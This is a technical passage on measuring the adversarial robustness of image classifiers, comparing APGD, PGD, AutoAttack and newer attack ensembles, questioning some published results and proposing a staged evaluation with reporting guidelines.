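The network by Carmon and colleagues ranked first under AutoAttack in the 2020 collection, where Croce and Hein measured 61.74% accuracy under APGD-CE. Doldo and colleagues tested it with nearly the same settings. Both papers used Croce and Hein's code, the cross-entropy loss, a limit of 8/255 and all 10,000 test images, and both list a clean accuracy of 89.69%. The difference is that Croce and Hein ran APGD once, whereas Doldo and colleagues ran it five times, with 100 iterations per run in both cases.

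Extra restarts can only break more images, apart from small random differences. The longer attack should therefore have left at most about 61.7%, but it left 69.35%.

The result for the CIFAR-10 transformer also looks wrong. Doldo and colleagues report 70.09%, but Melis and colleagues measured 59.7% under APGD-CE on 1,000 images, apparently with the same network. The difference is more than six standard errors.

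Their PGD figures seem sound. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* lists 60.64% for the Carmon network under PGD with a different loss, close to their 62.02%. So something probably went wrong in the APGD runs, at least on these two models, but the published settings don't show what.

This removes most of the support for the claim. With Croce and Hein's figure, APGD is 0.28 points stronger than PGD on the Carmon network and uses a fifth of the iterations. The two other large gaps have no independent check, but they are about as large as the doubtful ones. APGD is ahead on two of the three models where the attacks nearly agree.

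PGD with a step size of ε/4 is often about as strong as APGD-CE, and cycle detection can greatly reduce the compute it needs. On the CIFAR-100 transformer, PGD with cycle detection came within half a point of APGD while using a twelfth of the iterations on unbroken images.

Doldo and colleagues also object that the 2020 comparison was unfair to PGD, because PGD wasted part of each restart cycling through the same points. If it moved to a new starting point after each cycle, it could try many more starting points. The objection is reasonable, but in their own tests this change lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points.

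### The same attack from different libraries

An evaluator who uses a single attack also depends on a single implementation of it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, from six libraries and the original developers' code. It allowed 2,000 passes per image for each implementation and measured how small a change each one needed to fool the model.

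Their score, called optimality, comes from a plot of robust accuracy against the perturbation limit. A stronger attack brings the curve down sooner and leaves less area under it:

optimality = (R − A) / (R − A*)

Here A is the area for the attack being scored, A* is the area for the best results of all the attacks combined, and R is the area if no attack ever succeeded. If R is 9, A is 4 and A* is 3, the attack scores 5/6, or 83%.

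On CIFAR-10 under l-infinity limits, APGD scored 97.5% with the original code and 77.5% with the ART library. Under l1 limits, the scores were 90.9% and 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to ART's default of restarting APGD five times, while the original code runs it once. They had to repeat the attack at many limits to find the smallest successful change, and ART's restarts used up the 2,000 allowed passes before the search reached the smaller limits.

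This makes the ART result less alarming. In an ordinary evaluation at one perturbation limit, with no cap on passes, five restarts would make the attack stronger. The scores also cover every perturbation size, so a 20-point drop in optimality does not mean a 20-point error in robust accuracy at 8/255.

A difference on ImageNet is harder to explain. Under l-infinity limits, APGD scored 97% with the AdvLib library and 39.1% with the original code. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original uses cross-entropy. The loss is unlikely to be the whole reason, because cross-entropy was slightly stronger when Croce and Hein tested a robust ImageNet model. They measured 31.0% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 32.0% with untargeted DLR.

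Some of the bugs that Cinà and colleagues found crash the program, but a bad default is harder to notice because it produces a believable number. *Evaluating the Evaluators* urges practitioners to audit attack code before they use it, but few will read it line by line. A quicker check is to run the attack on a public model with a known result. The Carmon network should have about 61.7% robust accuracy under APGD-CE and 59.5% under APGD-T, so an evaluator who got 69.35% would know that something was wrong.

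### Better starting points and better use of steps

Adaptive Auto Attack changes both where the attack starts and which images it works on. Before each run, a few steps move the image to raise a weighted sum of the logits, Σ wᵢzᵢ. A negative weight for the correct class and a positive one for a wrong class push the image towards misclassification.

The weights are random in the first round. The attack records which ones led to success, then draws later weights that tend to have the same signs. On some defences, the successful starts raised the correct class's logit, when one would expect them to lower it. The paper suggests gradient masking as a possible reason.

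At each restart, the attack also ranks the images by loss and skips those with the lowest loss, which it is unlikely to break. The share skipped rises from zero to 97%, while the runs on the remaining images lengthen from 25 steps to 50. A skipped image counts as robust, so skipping one wrongly can raise the measured robust accuracy but never lower it.

Adaptive Auto Attack matched or beat AutoAttack on all 47 defences tested, by 0.1 points on average. It used about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes.

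The savings were much smaller on three defences (Feature Scatter, Interpolation and Sensible), with about 2.7 times fewer forward passes and 1.5 times fewer backward passes. APGD-CE overestimates the robustness of these models by 22 to 35 points, so an attack that still breaks them with less computation is valuable. On Feature Scatter, ordinary PGD left 52.98% robust accuracy. Better starting points reduced this to 38.08%, and skipping images to 36.72%.

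SDM is another strong gradient attack, and it uses 15% to 20% as much compute as AutoAttack. Neither SDM nor Adaptive Auto Attack includes a gradient-free search, so both could overestimate the robustness of a network such as k-winners-take-all.

### Replacing one part of the ensemble

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, replaced APGD-T in AutoAttack with an attack that searches for the smallest l2 change that fools the model. It moves to the decision boundary by treating the model as linear at each step, much as FAB does. Then it corrects the direction so that the change is closer to perpendicular to the boundary, since the shortest route to a surface meets it at a right angle. It repeats this up to ten times.

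The new ensemble, AutoAttack++, needed 1.3 to 2.9 times fewer gradients on six robust CIFAR-10 models. But gradient counts leave out Square Attack's forward passes. For an input that withstands every attack, removing APGD-T cuts total passes by at most 19%, even if its replacement uses none.

In the accuracy results, AutoAttack++ was 0.8 points weaker than AutoAttack on one model and about 4 points stronger on two others. Those gains are hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the old and new attacks differed on only a few of 1,000 images. The tests also cover only l2 limits, where APGD-CE already does fairly well.

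### Letting a program choose the attacks

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automated the choice of attacks in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. Their program, AutoAE, starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack that breaks the most new images per iteration.

Suppose attack A breaks 300 images in 30 iterations and attack B breaks 360 in 60. A is added first because it breaks ten images per iteration, while B breaks six. If only 90 of B's images are ones that A missed, B's rate drops to 1.5 new images per iteration. A third attack that breaks 40 new images in 20 iterations, or two per iteration, would then be added before B. For the model and images used to build the ensemble, choosing attacks this way guarantees at least 63% of the best success rate possible with the same number of iterations.

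Liu, Peng and Tang capped the total at 1,000 iterations and built the l-infinity ensemble on a CIFAR-10 model that ranked only 49th on RobustBench. They then used it, and a separate l2 ensemble, unchanged on stronger defences. AutoAE equalled or beat the other ensembles on all but one of 45 defences. Each ensemble takes GPU time to build but only has to be built once.

Several papers tested the Carmon network at the same limit, which allows a rough comparison:

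| Method | Passes per test image, roughly | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 200 | 61.74% |
| PGD with cycle detection, up to 500 steps | 430 | 62.02% |
| Adaptive Auto Attack | 610 | 59.42% |
| AutoAE | under 2,000 | 59.38% |
| AutoAttack | 5,900 | 59.53% |

Adaptive Auto Attack takes about three times the computation of APGD-CE and, on this model, removes APGD-CE's overestimate of robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack. Cycle detection leaves the overestimate in place.

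One AutoAE result needs checking. Liu, Peng and Tang measured 46.3% robust accuracy for the top CIFAR-10 defence with an ensemble built specially for it, compared with 66.53% with the general ensemble. Both ensembles were built from the same pool of attacks, so the 20-point difference is more likely to come from an error, such as image changes larger than the limit, than from a real weakness. A separate program could check this by testing the saved images on the original model.

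### A staged evaluation

Evaluators can also save most of the computation with AutoAttack's own code, by running its parts in stages:

1. Run APGD-CE on every test image.
2. Run APGD-T on the images that survive.
3. Run FAB-T and Square Attack on a random sample of the images that survive both.
4. Run the full ensemble on the leading defences.

Melis and colleagues' advice for ordinary robust models amounts to stopping after APGD-T. The random sample tests whether the model really is ordinary.

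Evaluating their WideResNet, which has 67.8% robust accuracy, on 10,000 images takes about 2.0 million passes with APGD-CE and about 12.2 million with APGD-T. FAB-T and Square Attack need up to 7,727 passes per image, so running them on a sample of 300 images adds 2.3 million. The total is 16.5 million, compared with about 67 million for the full ensemble. At the speeds Melis and colleagues measured, the evaluation would take about 1.8 hours instead of 6.8.

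If FAB-T and Square Attack would break a share q of all the survivors, the chance that they break none of the 300 images is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when q is about 1%. So if none of the 300 breaks, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the two attacks would break at most about 1% of the survivors, which is 0.7 points of robust accuracy for this model. If three images break, the upper limit rises to about 2.6% of survivors.

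These limits apply only to the two attacks at the settings used, and an adaptive attack could still break many more images. The sample also has to be random, since the first 300 survivors in a sorted dataset might all belong to one class.

A sample of 300 images is easily enough to detect severe gradient masking. On Melis and colleagues' k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack broke about 45% of the images that had survived the gradient attacks, so even ten images would almost certainly have included a success. Mild masking is easier to miss. On the WideResNet, a drop of only about 0.3% of survivors triggers AutoAttack's warning. At that rate, a sample of 300 has a 59% chance of including at least one success, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,000 images.

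If Square Attack breaks any sampled image, the evaluator should run it on all the surviving images and consider an adaptive attack. On MNIST, where Square Attack is usually the strongest of the four attacks, it makes sense to skip the sample and run it on everything. Randomised defences need averaged gradients from the start.

The last stage can be very short when the goal is to rank defences. The evaluator runs the full ensemble on the defence that leads after APGD-T, then rules out every rival whose APGD-T score is already lower than the leader's final score.

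In Croce and Hein's collection of 25 CIFAR-10 models, the Carmon network led by more than three points under APGD-T, and its accuracy fell by only 0.01 points under the full ensemble. Running the full ensemble on that network alone, instead of on all 25, would have been enough to identify the top model under AutoAttack.

### What to report

A short evaluation is much easier to trust if readers can tell exactly what the evaluator ran. A paper should give:

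- **Loss and targets:** cross-entropy or DLR, untargeted or targeted, and the number of target classes.
- **Iterations and restarts:** both numbers, because 500 iterations could be one long run or five short ones.
- **Sample:** the number of test images, how the evaluator chose them, and whether every defence faced the same ones.
- **Precision:** 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic.
- **Code:** the library, its version and any changed defaults, with the result on a public model as a check.
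- **Scores by stage:** robust accuracy after each attack, and the number of sampled survivors that broke.

A paper can report all of this in a few lines, for example: "We used the AutoAttack code (version given) in 32-bit precision on all 10,000 test images, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. We ran APGD-CE once for 100 iterations, then APGD-T on nine target classes for 100 iterations each. FAB-T and Square Attack broke none of 300 randomly chosen images that had survived both attacks."

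Evaluators can also publish a list of the images on which each attack succeeded. Anyone with a new attack can then run it only on the remaining images and add its successes to the earlier ones.
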